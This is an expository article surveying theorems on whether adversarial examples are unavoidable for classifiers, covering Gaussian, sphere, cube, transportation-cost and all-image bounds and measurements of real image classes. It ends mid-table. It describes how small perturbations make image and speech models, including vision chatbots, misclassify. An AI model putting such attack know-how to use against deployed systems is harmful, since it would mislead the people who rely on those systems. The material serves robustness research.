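# Do impossibility results for adversarial robustness apply to natural images and speech?

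## What would it mean for an impossibility theorem to apply to real data?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that assigns a label to each input, gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example, in which a neural network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such pictures by searching for the small change that most increased a network's prediction error. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different pictures, make errors, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Researchers now run this kind of attack on speech recognisers and on chatbots that accept pictures.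 *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), for instance, tests attacks on LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer text questions about pictures.

Engineers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and attackers have broken most of them quickly. From 2018 on, several groups of theorists offered an explanation. They proved that if inputs come from certain distributions, such as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution on a sphere or a cube, then any classifier that makes some mistakes on ordinary inputs has adversarial examples close to nearly all ordinary inputs. The proofs assume nothing about how the classifier works, but they assume a great deal about the inputs. Photographs and voice recordings are not uniformly distributed on a sphere, for example, so whether such a theorem applies to them depends on which of its assumptions have a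 counterpart in real data.

### From distances to adversarial risk

A computer stores an input as a list of n numbers, and n is the input dimension. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072, with three colour values per pixel. At 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. The size of a change is a distance between two such lists, and three distances dominate the literature:

- The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
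- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate.
- The Hamming distance is the number of coordinates that differ, by however much.

Different distances can give very different sizes for the same change. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker shifts every value by 8/255. The change has an ℓ∞ size of 0.031, an ℓ2 size of 1.74 for the small picture and 12.2 for the large one, and the maximum possible Hamming size. Turning a single black pixel white has an ℓ2 size of 1.73, almost the same as the shift of the small picture, but an ℓ∞ size of 1 and a Hamming size of only 3.

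The error region E is the set of inputs x for which the classifier f disagrees with the true labelling c, so that f(x) ≠ c(x). If inputs come from a distribution P, the error rate without any attack is α = P(E). The ε-expansion of E, written E_ε, is the set of points within distance ε of E. An input has an adversarial example within distance ε exactly when it lies in E_ε, so the adversarial risk, which is the probability that a random input has such an example, is P(E_ε).

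How large that number must be depends on how fast sets grow when they expand. The concentration function records the slowest possible growth:

h(α, ε) = the infimum of P(A_ε) over all sets A with P(A) ≥ α.

In words, it is the smallest probability that an ε-expansion can have, given that the set itself has probability at least α. The error region is one of the sets A in that competition, so

adversarial risk = P(E_ε) ≥ h(α, ε).

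Concentration of measure means that every set of non-negligible probability lies close to almost all of the distribution, so h(α, ε) is near 1 even for small α and ε. An isoperimetric inequality is a lower bound on how fast the probability of a set grows as the set expands, and any such inequality for P is also a lower bound on adversarial risk.

A particular classifier's adversarial risk may be well above h(α, ε), because its error region can contain strange inputs that P almost never produces, which raise the adversarial risk without raising α. For the best possible classifier, the bound is exact. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines intrinsic robustness as the highest robustness that any classifier with error at least α could have, which equals 1 − h(α, ε). A low h shows only that a robust classifier could exist, and training one might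 be much harder or infeasible. The inequality also proves that a nearby error exists without showing an attacker how to find it. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) set out to find such errors for some distributions.

Many papers use an older concentration function, which fixes α at one half and reports the probability left outside the expansion. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) shows why results in that form still constrain small error regions. Suppose that expanding any set with at least half the probability by a distance b leaves out less than α. Then the b-expansion of an error region E with probability α must cover more than half of the distribution. Otherwise, the inputs farther than b from E would have at least half the probability, so their own b-expansion would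 leave out less than α and would have to overlap E. This is impossible because those inputs are all farther than b from E. A further expansion takes the covered half to nearly everything.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The phrase "gets it wrong" hides a choice. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions then in use by what each compares with the classifier's answer. With x for the original input and x′ for the changed one, they are:

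- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier is wrong about the changed input.
- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier has switched its answer, and the truth plays no part.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier fails to give the label of the original input.

The definitions of an adversarial example all agree if the classifier labels x correctly and the change to x does not change its true label. The error-region and corrupted-instance definitions agree whenever the true label is unchanged. Both conditions nearly hold for an accurate image classifier and changes that people cannot see, so Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, call the definitions nearly equivalent in practice.

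The prediction-change and error-region definitions can give very different results when a small change to an input can alter its correct answer. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules of the form "answer yes if all of these bits are 1", applied to random strings of bits. In one case covered by their formulas, the true rule depends on two bits, while the classifier answers yes only if 100 bits, including those two, are all 1. An attacker has to flip about 50 bits on average to change the classifier's answer, so it looks very robust by the prediction-change definition. But setting the two bits in the true rule to 1 makes the correct answer yes, while the classifier almost certainly still answers no, so two flips are nearly always enough to cause an error by the error-region definition.

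The choice of definition also matters for a perfect classifier. Its error region is empty, so its adversarial risk under the error-region definition is zero at every ε, and the inequality P(E_ε) ≥ h(α, ε) doesn't constrain it. Under the prediction-change or corrupted-instance definition, a perfect classifier can still have adversarial examples, because any input within ε of the true border between two classes has one. Some of the impossibility theorems, including one for the cube, use the prediction-change definition, so they apply to perfect classifiers too.

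### The Gaussian case in numbers

In the standard Gaussian distribution each of the n coordinates is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in 1974 that among all sets of a given probability the half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, grows most slowly. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, and both Shafahi and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), and Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, rely on it. For every set E and the ℓ2 distance,

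P(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(E)) + ε),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so that Φ(t) is the probability that a single draw falls below t. A half-space gives equality. Expanding a half-space by ε merely slides its boundary by ε, which reduces the whole n-dimensional problem to one bell curve.

If a classifier has an error rate of 1%, the boundary of the slowest-growing error region is 2.33 from the centre of the distribution, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. Expanding the region by 2.33 moves its boundary to the centre, so the region then contains half of all inputs. Expanding it by the same amount again raises the share to 99%, for a total expansion of ε = 4.65 after rounding. Every other error region of probability 1% reaches 99% at the same ε or a smaller one.

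We can judge whether 4.65 is a small distance by comparing it with the norm of a typical input, which is its distance from the origin. The squared coordinates average 1 each, so this norm is about √n, or 55.4 for n = 3,072 and 388 for n = 150,528.

| Expansion ε | Adversarial risk is at least | ε as a share of the typical norm, n = 3,072 | The same, n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
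| 1 | 9% | 1.8% | 0.26% |
| 2 | 37% | 3.6% | 0.52% |
| 2.33 | 50% | 4.2% | 0.60% |
| 3 | 75% | 5.4% | 0.77% |
| 4.65 | 99% | 8.4% | 1.2% |

The inequality does not depend on the dimension n. Dimension matters only because typical inputs have larger norms as n grows, while the distance to the nearest error stays the same. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues express the same effect as a mean squared error, ε²/n, which here falls from 0.0070 to 0.00014 between the two picture sizes. Greater accuracy helps little. A classifier that errs once in a million inputs has Φ⁻¹(P(E)) = −4.75, so the inequality guarantees 99% adversarial risk once ε reaches 7.08, about 1.5 times the value for a classifier that errs on 1% of inputs.

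### What has to carry over

An impossibility theorem depends on a distribution, a constant that sets the distribution's scale, and a way of measuring distance. It applies to photographs or speech only to the extent that all three fit that data.

The definition of h allows it to be small for some distributions. Suppose one picture in a hundred belongs to a tight cluster at distance 10 from all the other pictures, and a classifier errs on exactly this cluster. Expanding the error region by less than 10 reaches no other picture, so the adversarial risk stays at 1%. The theorems exclude such arrangements by assumption. Ford and colleagues explain that a proof of this kind needs precise knowledge of the distribution, so the results typically concern "toy" distributions. Gilmer and colleagues had already asked in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) whether their conclusions about spheres held for real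 data sets, and their early experiments suggested a more complicated relationship between error rate and adversarial examples. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar and colleagues left it to future work to find out whether the space of images is concentrated. Eight years later, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues wrote that researchers still rarely check these assumptions, and their own measurements found the mass of real image classes confined to far smaller regions than the theorems usually assume.

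Photographs could meet the condition indirectly. If a smooth generator produced them, mapping nearby Gaussian latent vectors to nearby images, then concentration in the latent space could carry over to the images. Applying the theorem would then require an assumption about the generator instead of a direct assumption about the image distribution.

If every coordinate of a Gaussian has standard deviation σ instead of 1, the distance an error region must expand to go from covering 1% of inputs to covering 99% becomes 4.65σ. The typical norm becomes σ√n, so the percentages in the table stay the same. They change if the spread is uneven. Suppose a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has standard deviation 1 in one direction and 0.01 in each of the others. The root-mean-square norm of an input is only 1.14, but an error region whose boundary cuts across the wide direction still has to expand by 4.65,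 about four times the norm, to cover 99% of inputs. The theorem therefore no longer implies that errors lie close to typical inputs, even though the distribution is Gaussian and the dimension is as high as before. For real data, we can conclude very little from the number of pixels without measuring the spread.

Asymptotic statements make this constant easy to overlook. One theorem may guarantee adversarial examples at a distance of order 1/√n and another at a distance of order √n, but Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the difference is often one of units. The 1/√n bounds apply to spaces where two random inputs are typically about 1 apart, and the √n bounds to spaces where they are about n apart, such as random bit strings under Hamming distance. In both cases the change relative to the typical distance shrinks like 1/√n, but whether it is small at the input sizes people use depends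 on the constant. For uniformly random bits, Diochnos and colleagues calculated that about 2.34√n flips raise the risk from 1% to 99%, which is 74 bits out of 1,000 or 234 out of 10,000.

A norm is a stand-in for what matters to people, which is whether they notice a change. For photographs, the ℓ2 norm can be a fair stand-in. Ford and colleagues took pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and searched for the change of a given ℓ2 size that most reduced SSIM, a measure of how alike two images look. They saw almost no difference below a distance of 5. A theorem in Hamming distance would be much less informative about noticeable changes, because Hamming distance doesn't limit how much each coordinate can change, and a few hundred arbitrary colour values can show up as bright specks.

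A bound on the total ℓ2 change to a recording cannot by itself determine what a listener will notice. In *TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of attacks on speech recognisers, the adversarial noise is 27 decibels below the speech, with about 1/500 of its energy, so its ℓ2 norm is around 4.5% of the recording's. Over some four hours of Polish speech, the altered recordings scored 0.97 out of 1 on STOI, a measure of intelligibility, but 3.0 on PESQ, a measure of perceived quality that runs to about 4.5. The lower quality score came mainly from a steady hiss that may be faintly audible in the pauses between words, since noise that goes unnoticed under a word can be heard in a silence. A norm bound can also exclude changes that people would not notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel can be a large change in ℓ2 even though the picture looks the same, and Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge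 in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* that limits on a norm cover only some of the possible adversaries.

Diochnos and colleagues, who proved some of these theorems, wrote in 2018 that no bound then in the literature covered a distribution that generates images or voices. In *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody strengthened some of the existence proofs into polynomial-time attacks, but they also cautioned that their attacks "do not rule out the possibility of robust classifiers" for inputs such as images or voice.

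## What has been proved for spheres, cubes and Gaussians?

In a standard Gaussian distribution, a classifier with an error rate of 1% has an adversarial risk of at least 99% at a distance of 4.65. Between 2018 and 2021, theorists proved similar results for spheres, for cubes, for any inputs with independent coordinates and for the set of all possible images. The proofs all start from a set that the classifier cannot avoid having, such as its error region. They then use some property of the inputs to show that the set's share of the inputs grows quickly as the set expands to include nearby points.

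### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a version of the *Adversarial Spheres* paper, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a problem simple enough to analyse completely. Each input is drawn uniformly from one of two equally likely spheres centred on the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the input came from, and comparing the input's norm with a threshold solves the problem perfectly.

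Their theorem says that if a classifier mislabels a share α of the inner sphere, with α at most one half, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error on it is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√n. The proof relies on a 1977 result by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman. Among all sets of a given probability on a sphere, a cap (the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut) has the largest average distance from the other points, so it is enough to calculate the distance for a cap. One coordinate of a random point on the sphere behaves almost like a Gaussian draw with standard deviation 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. A cap with 1% of the probability starts only 2.33/√n above the equator, which is 0.104 for n = 500. By comparison, two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and the closest pair in a sample of 10,000 points was 1.25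 apart.

The proof depends on the sphere having the same small spread in every direction, so the errors can't be far from the other points, wherever they are placed. If the inputs were in two small patches at opposite poles, a classifier could be wrong on one whole patch, and points in the other patch would be almost 2 away from the nearest error.

*Adversarial Spheres* then describes networks trained on the problem with n = 500. One with two hidden layers saw 50 million training points and made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A search for rare errors moved a point in small steps that increased the network's loss and rescaled it to its original norm after each step, so the point stayed on its own sphere and its true label never changed. This search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By the cap formula, an error region with a probability of one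 in ten million could lie 0.23 away, so the network's errors were somewhat closer than they had to be. Several defences of the time relied on the idea that adversarial examples lie outside the data distribution, and the result also counts against that idea. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors, although some may have existed.

The paper compares 60 networks, covering three architectures, five training-set sizes and four random starts for each combination. The largest network had eight layers and 29 million parameters. Each network was measured several times during training. Its error rate was estimated from a million random points, and its average distance to the nearest error from searches at 100 points. Every measured distance was close to the largest that the theorem allows at that error rate. A few were slightly above it, because both estimates are noisy and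 the search can miss the nearest error. On this problem, then, the networks could become noticeably more robust only by making fewer errors.

One of the three architectures shows how a network can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. It squares its hidden values, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1, where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation and the α's are learned coefficients. The network classifies every point correctly exactly when all the coefficients lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. Trained on unlimited data, it reached such a solution and had no adversarial examples. Trained on a million points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but at least 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the range. For a random input, the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out in the sum. An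 attacker can undo the cancellation by moving the input towards an axis with a wrong coefficient.

Gilmer and colleagues thought a similar theorem was plausible for a Gaussian with different spreads in different directions, if enough of the spreads were large. But on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, they could construct an error region much farther from typical digits than a trained network's errors were.

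### Independent coordinates

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar and colleagues replaced the sphere with a general condition. A sequence of distributions, one for each dimension n, is a normal Lévy family if expanding any set with at least half the probability by a distance b leaves out at most

k₁ · exp(−k₂b²n),

where the constants k₁ and k₂ don't depend on n. If we apply this bound once to reach half of the inputs and again to reach nearly all of them, a classifier with error rate α has an adversarial risk of at least 1 − γ at every distance greater than

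(√ln(k₁/α) + √ln(k₁/γ)) / √(k₂n).

The bound on the distance to the nearest error depends on the error rate only through the square root of a logarithm. So even if a classifier's error rate falls towards zero as n grows, the distance still shrinks to zero unless the error rate falls exponentially or faster.

Mathematicians had already found many normal Lévy families, including the sphere, the cube, the solid ball and the Gaussian, each scaled so that typical distances stay near 1, as well as random permutations and random rotations. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to study convolutional networks with random weights.

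The broadest example is any distribution with independent coordinates, under Hamming distance. Each coordinate can have a different distribution, of any kind. Talagrand proved in 1995 that the points within b coordinate changes of a set S have total probability at least 1 − exp(−b²/n)/P(S), where n is the number of coordinates. Raising a 1% error rate to a 99% adversarial risk therefore takes at most 3.03√n changes, or 168 of the 3,072 colour values in a 32-by-32 picture. Diochnos and colleagues calculated the figure directly for uniformly random bits and got a result about 23% lower. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that their general method gives worse constants than proofs tailored to one distribution.

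This result holds for any distribution of the individual colour values, provided they are independent of each other. Suppose every colour value in a picture is a copy of one coin flip, so that half of the pictures are entirely black and half entirely white. A classifier that is wrong on exactly the white pictures has an error rate of 50%, but all n colour values in a black picture must change to turn it into an error. Real photographs are between these two cases, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

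The same paper has a version for the prediction-change definition that holds even if the classifier makes no errors. It requires only that no single label covers nearly all of the inputs. One can then split the labels into two groups, neither with negligible probability. The inputs close to each group include nearly all inputs, so most inputs are close to both groups and therefore to an input with a different label.

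Researchers often assume that training examples are drawn independently, which is much easier to defend than assuming that pixels are independent. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore applied Talagrand's inequality to whole training sets, treating each example as one coordinate. If a deterministic learning algorithm has a 1% chance of producing a model with some bad property, an attacker who sees the whole training set can raise that chance to 99% by replacing at most 3.03√m of its m examples with other correctly labelled ones. For a set of 50,000 examples, that is at most 679 replacements, or 1.4%.

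### A cube with bounded density

Pictures with colour values between 0 and 1 lie in the unit cube, so the cube is a more natural setting for them than a sphere. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* lets each class have its own distribution in the cube, as long as its density never exceeds some number U. The uniform distribution over the whole cube has U = 1, and a class that is uniform over a region of volume v has U = 1/v.

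Take any classifier and any class to which it assigns at most half of the cube's volume. At most one class can fail this condition. Draw a random input x from the chosen class. The theorem states that with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

either the classifier mislabels x, or some point within ℓ2 distance ε of x receives a different label. (The formula printed with the theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, but the inequality from which it follows gives −πε².)

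That inequality follows from the Gaussian one. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector produces a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so this map multiplies every distance by at most that factor. Expanding a set in the cube by ε therefore covers at least as large a fraction of the cube as expanding the corresponding Gaussian set by about 2.5ε covers of the Gaussian distribution. If a set has at least half the volume of the cube, its ε-expansion leaves out at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the volume.

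In the rest of the proof, an input is safe if the classifier labels it correctly and no change of size ε alters the label. A safe input of the chosen class must therefore lie more than ε from every point outside the region that the classifier assigns to that class. The points outside this region make up at least half of the cube, so their ε-expansion covers all but a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). All the safe inputs of the class lie in this remainder. Since the density of the class is at most U, the total probability of these inputs is at most U times the volume of the remainder.

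This argument doesn't use the true labels of nearby points, so the theorem also applies to perfect classifiers. Suppose one class is uniform over the half of the cube where the first colour value is below 1/2, and the other class is uniform over the other half. A perfect classifier exists, but every input is within 0.5 of the other class. The nearby points that this classifier labels differently belong to the other class, so it labels them correctly. For a perfect classifier, the theorem shows that the classes are close together. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues accordingly list it under the prediction-change definition, separately from the theorems about error regions.

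The size of U decides whether the guarantee is useful. With U = 1, the guarantee reaches 99% at ε = 0.95. For large U, the required ε is roughly √(ln U/π), which grows so slowly that it is only 8.6 at U = 10¹⁰⁰, while two random points in the cube for 224-by-224 colour pictures (n = 150,528) are about 158 apart. But U can grow extremely fast with the dimension. If every colour value in such a picture is confined to 99.85% of its range, U is already 10¹⁰⁰. If each is confined to 90%, the required ε is about 71, almost half the distance between two random points.

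The theorem is weak for the ℓ∞ distance, which many attack papers use. In the example with two half-cubes, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 moves the first colour value by at most 0.031, so it can change the label of only about 6% of inputs, however many other values the attacker shifts. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that their ℓ∞ bound was close to the best possible. For changes to a limited number of colour values, they derived a separate bound, 1 − 2U · exp(−ε²/n), where ε is now the number of values changed. With U = 1, this bound reaches 99% when 128 of 3,072 values are changed.

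A classifier that may answer "I don't know" could label only a tiny part of the cube and avoid dangerous confusions between classes, but an attacker could still push images into the unlabelled part.

### Transportation cost

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, brought most of these cases under a single assumption about each class. It compares two ways of measuring how far a distribution ν is from the class distribution μ. The relative entropy KL(ν‖μ) measures how much the probabilities differ. The transportation distance W₂(ν, μ) is the root-mean-square distance that probability has to travel to turn μ into ν by the cheapest plan. The class satisfies the transportation-cost inequality with scale σ if

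W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ · √(2 KL(ν‖μ)) for every distribution ν.

In other words, a modest change in probabilities never requires moving much probability over a long distance.

The proof is short. Let B be the set of inputs that the classifier doesn't assign to the class, with probability α under μ, and let S be the set of inputs farther than ε from B. Restricting μ to B gives a distribution with relative entropy ln(1/α), so moving μ onto B costs at most σ√(2 ln(1/α)). For the same reason, moving μ onto S costs at most σ√(2 ln(1/P(S))). Going from B to S by way of μ costs at most the sum of the two. But every point of S is farther than ε from B, so the cost is also at least ε:

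ε ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/α)) + σ√(2 ln(1/P(S))).

Once ε exceeds the first term on the right, the upper bound on P(S) falls like a Gaussian tail. With an error rate of 1% on the class, the first term is 3.03σ, and the adversarial risk reaches 99% at 6.07σ. The exact figure for a Gaussian is 4.65σ, so the more general assumption gives a distance about 30% larger.

Many distributions satisfy the inequality. For a Gaussian, σ is the standard deviation in the direction of greatest spread. For a uniform distribution, σ is about r/√n on a sphere of radius r and 0.40 on the unit cube. A map with Lipschitz constant L multiplies σ by at most L, so the theorem also covers data from a smooth generator.

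Dohmatob's theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition. It measures distance along the support of the class's distribution, so the changed input is still a possible member of the class. The theorem applies only if α is greater than zero, so it does not cover a classifier that makes no errors on the class.

Dohmatob's corollary for the ℓ∞ distance does not hold. It states that the necessary change to each coordinate shrinks like σ/√n, but the proof assumes that an ℓ2 ball fits inside a smaller ℓ∞ ball, when in fact the ℓ∞ ball fits inside the ℓ2 ball. One counterexample is a standard Gaussian with n = 3,072 and a classifier that errs when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33. The corollary predicts an adversarial risk of 99% for an ℓ∞ change of 0.11, but the true risk is 1.3%, since the attacker can move the first coordinate by only 0.11. Dohmatob also attacked a network trained on MNIST under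 the ℓ∞ distance and saw its accuracy fall slowly at first and then steeply. This is weak evidence that the assumption holds for digits, because the prediction came from the faulty corollary and accuracy can fall in this way for many other reasons.

### Every possible image

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, counted every possible image of a given size and colour depth equally and made no assumption about where images come from. They proved that in any class containing at most half of these images, the share that keep their label under every change to at most 2 + c√n of their n colour values is less than 2exp(−2c²). An attacker can therefore change the label of more than 99% of the images in the class by altering at most 92 colour values in an image that has 3,072, or 633 in one that has 150,528.

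The proof uses a network in which two images are joined if they differ in exactly one colour value, so the number of steps between images is their Hamming distance. If a large part of a class were robust to d changes, all images within d steps of that part would also belong to the class. But sets in this network expand so quickly that there would be more such images than the class contains, which is a contradiction. Small sets expand even faster in proportion to their size, so the theorem also holds for tiny classes. By contrast, theorems that start from an error region are not useful once the region's probability is exponentially small.

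Dai and Gifford showed that the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. They used a classifier that adds up all the colour values and labels an image "bright" if the total exceeds half of its maximum and "dark" otherwise. At least 1% of one of these classes is robust to 11 changes when n = 3,072, and to 94 when n = 150,528.

Dai and Gifford also applied the theorem to people. In their example, a person in a room labels each image that appears on a screen, but leaves it unlabelled if it looks like static. A computer stores the answers so that a repeated image always gets the same label, which makes the whole arrangement a classifier. Most possible images are static, so fewer than half are labelled. The theorem then implies that changing a small number of colour values can turn most labelled images into unlabelled ones. Dai and Gifford had in mind changes that are few but clearly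 visible. Because the theorem applies to human vision too, it cannot explain why networks fail on changes that people don't notice.

The theorem is so general because it counts all possible images equally, but for the same reason it implies little about photographs. Photographs are a negligible fraction of the images that a classifier labels "cat", and all of them could be among the robust 1%. For example, suppose that photographs of different classes always differ in more than 2d colour values. A classifier could give each photograph's label to all images within d changes of it, which would make every photograph robust to d changes. Most images in each class would be near its edge, as the theorem requires, but they would be photographs with d colour values changed arbitrarily.

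### The theorems on two small clusters

The table gives the size of change at which each theorem guarantees an adversarial risk of 99%, or that 99% of a class can be relabelled. The initial error rate is 1% for theorems that need one. The figures for the sphere use the Gaussian approximation for a spherical cap.

| Inputs | Distance | Definition | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | ℓ2 | Error region | 4.65 | 4.65 |
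| Uniform on a sphere of radius 1 | ℓ2 | Error region | 0.084 | 0.012 |
| Independent coordinates | Hamming | Error region | 168 | 1,177 |
| Unit cube, density at most U = 1 | ℓ2 | Prediction change | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Unit cube, density at most U = 10¹⁰⁰ | ℓ2 | Prediction change | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Transportation-cost inequality with scale σ | Along the class's support | Corrupted instance | 6.07σ | 6.07σ |
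| All images, counted equally | Hamming | Prediction change | 92 | 633 |

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, as an example with two small clusters shows. Let n = 3,072. Suppose that one class consists of very dark pictures, with every colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1, and the other consists of very bright pictures, with every value drawn uniformly between 0.9 and 1. Dai and Gifford's classifier, which adds up the colour values, makes no errors on these inputs, and an attacker needs an ℓ2 change of at least 22 to alter any of its answers.

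The theorem for independent coordinates does not apply to the two classes together, because one colour value is enough to predict whether all the others are high or low. The cube theorem applies, but each class has a density of 10³⁰⁷², so the guarantee reaches 99% only at ε = 47, which is more than the distance of 44 between the clusters.

The transportation-cost theorem applies to one class at a time, so the gap between the classes doesn't affect it. Within each cluster, σ is only 0.04. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the dark pictures, 99% of all dark pictures lie within 0.24 of an error. The theorem doesn't limit a perfect classifier, though, and a perfect classifier is easy to find in this example.

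The outcome changes if both clusters belong to the same class, as photographs of cats by day and by night might. Shifting a small share δ of the probability from one cluster to the other produces a relative entropy of about 2δ² but a squared transportation distance of at least 44²δ. As δ shrinks, the ratio of transportation distance to the square root of relative entropy grows without limit, so no finite σ satisfies the inequality. A classifier could mislabel every night-time cat without making any errors near the daytime ones.

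Dai and Gifford's theorem still holds for the classifier that adds up colour values, because it concerns all possible pictures, not only the two clusters. Nearly all possible pictures are static with an average colour value very close to 1/2. About 99% of them lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.75 of the border between "bright" and "dark", while every picture that occurs in the example is at least 22 away from it.

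## Do real image classes meet the theorems' assumptions?

The cube theorem failed on the two small clusters because each class was packed into a tiny part of the cube. Photographs may be packed similarly, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) plots the values of two adjacent pixels in 100 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten kinds of object, and the points lie close to the diagonal. Whether the cube theorem is informative about photographs depends on how small a region of the cube they occupy.

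### Localised classes

A class is localised with rate a if a share of at least 1 − b of its probability lies in a set of volume at most C · exp(−an), where C is a constant. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised. (They call such a class "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure.)

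The theorem assumes that all possible inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and that the data stay away from its edge. If a classifier has an adversarial risk of at most b for ℓ2 changes of size ε, under the corrupted-instance definition, then at least one class has at least 1 − b of its probability in a set of volume at most C · exp(−εn). Here n is the number of input dimensions and C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. If there are K equally common classes, the same is true of every class, with b replaced by Kb.

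The proof starts from the region A that the classifier assigns to a class. Let A⁻ be the part of A whose points have only points of A within distance ε. Every safe input of the class lies in A⁻, and in at least one class the safe inputs make up a share of 1 − b or more. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a lower bound on how much the volume of a set grows when the set expands. Expanding A⁻ by ε never leaves A, and A is no larger than the unit ball, so the inequality implies

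Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(A⁻)^(1/n) + ε · Vol(A)^(1/n).

Therefore, Vol(A⁻) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ · Vol(A) ≤ exp(−εn) · Vol(A). In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface, so the safe interior is tiny.

This condition is less demanding than it sounds. A 96-by-96 colour picture has n = 27,648 colour values, and the cube of all such pictures fits into a ball of radius 83. Rescaling the ball to radius 1 turns an ℓ2 change of 1.66 into ε = 0.02, and the safe inputs can then fill at most about 10⁻²⁴⁰ of the region. But a cube with sides of 0.98 fills an even smaller share of the unit cube, while still covering 98% of the range of each colour value.

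### Why separation matters

Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues therefore gave a stronger, sufficient condition. Each class k must have a set Sₖ that contains at least 1 − b of the class's probability, and at most a fraction c of that class's probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then has an adversarial risk of at most b + c at distance ε.

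The classifier assigns the label k to every point that is within ε of Sₖ but not within ε of any other class's set. If an input in Sₖ is more than 2ε from the other sets, any change of size up to ε leaves it within ε of Sₖ and more than ε from the others, so its label stays k. This covers all inputs except the share b outside Sₖ and the share c near another class. The argument depends only on the gap between the sets, not on their volume.

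A gap of only ε between classes is not enough in general to guarantee a robust classifier, though Pal and colleagues suggested that a better construction might need no more than that. Suppose two equally common classes lie on parallel sheets 1.5ε apart. The point halfway between two facing inputs is within ε of both, and whatever label the classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them. At least half of all inputs therefore have an adversarial example.

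Their example on the unit sphere shows how an impossibility theorem can fail to cover a localised class. One class surrounds a pole, with all angles from the pole up to 0.1 equally likely, and the other is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class has no upper limit at the pole, so a density theorem like the one for the cube does not guarantee that adversarial examples exist. A flat cut between the classes leaves almost all of the second class safe, because most of a high-dimensional sphere is near the equator. The first class is less secure, since a change of 0.01 can push a tenth of its inputs across the cut.

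### Measuring the volume of image classes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure localisation in real images. They used 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 pictures from ten image generators, labelled by generator. They shrank high-resolution originals to several sizes, so that n changed while the content stayed the same.

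For each class they computed the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. They then took the smallest box with sides along these directions that contained every picture of the class, and defined

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n.

The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is e^(−λ). For an average class of seeds, λ was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96, so this mean fell from 0.45 to 0.054.

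| Pictures | 32×32 | 48×48 | 64×64 | 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, class average | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
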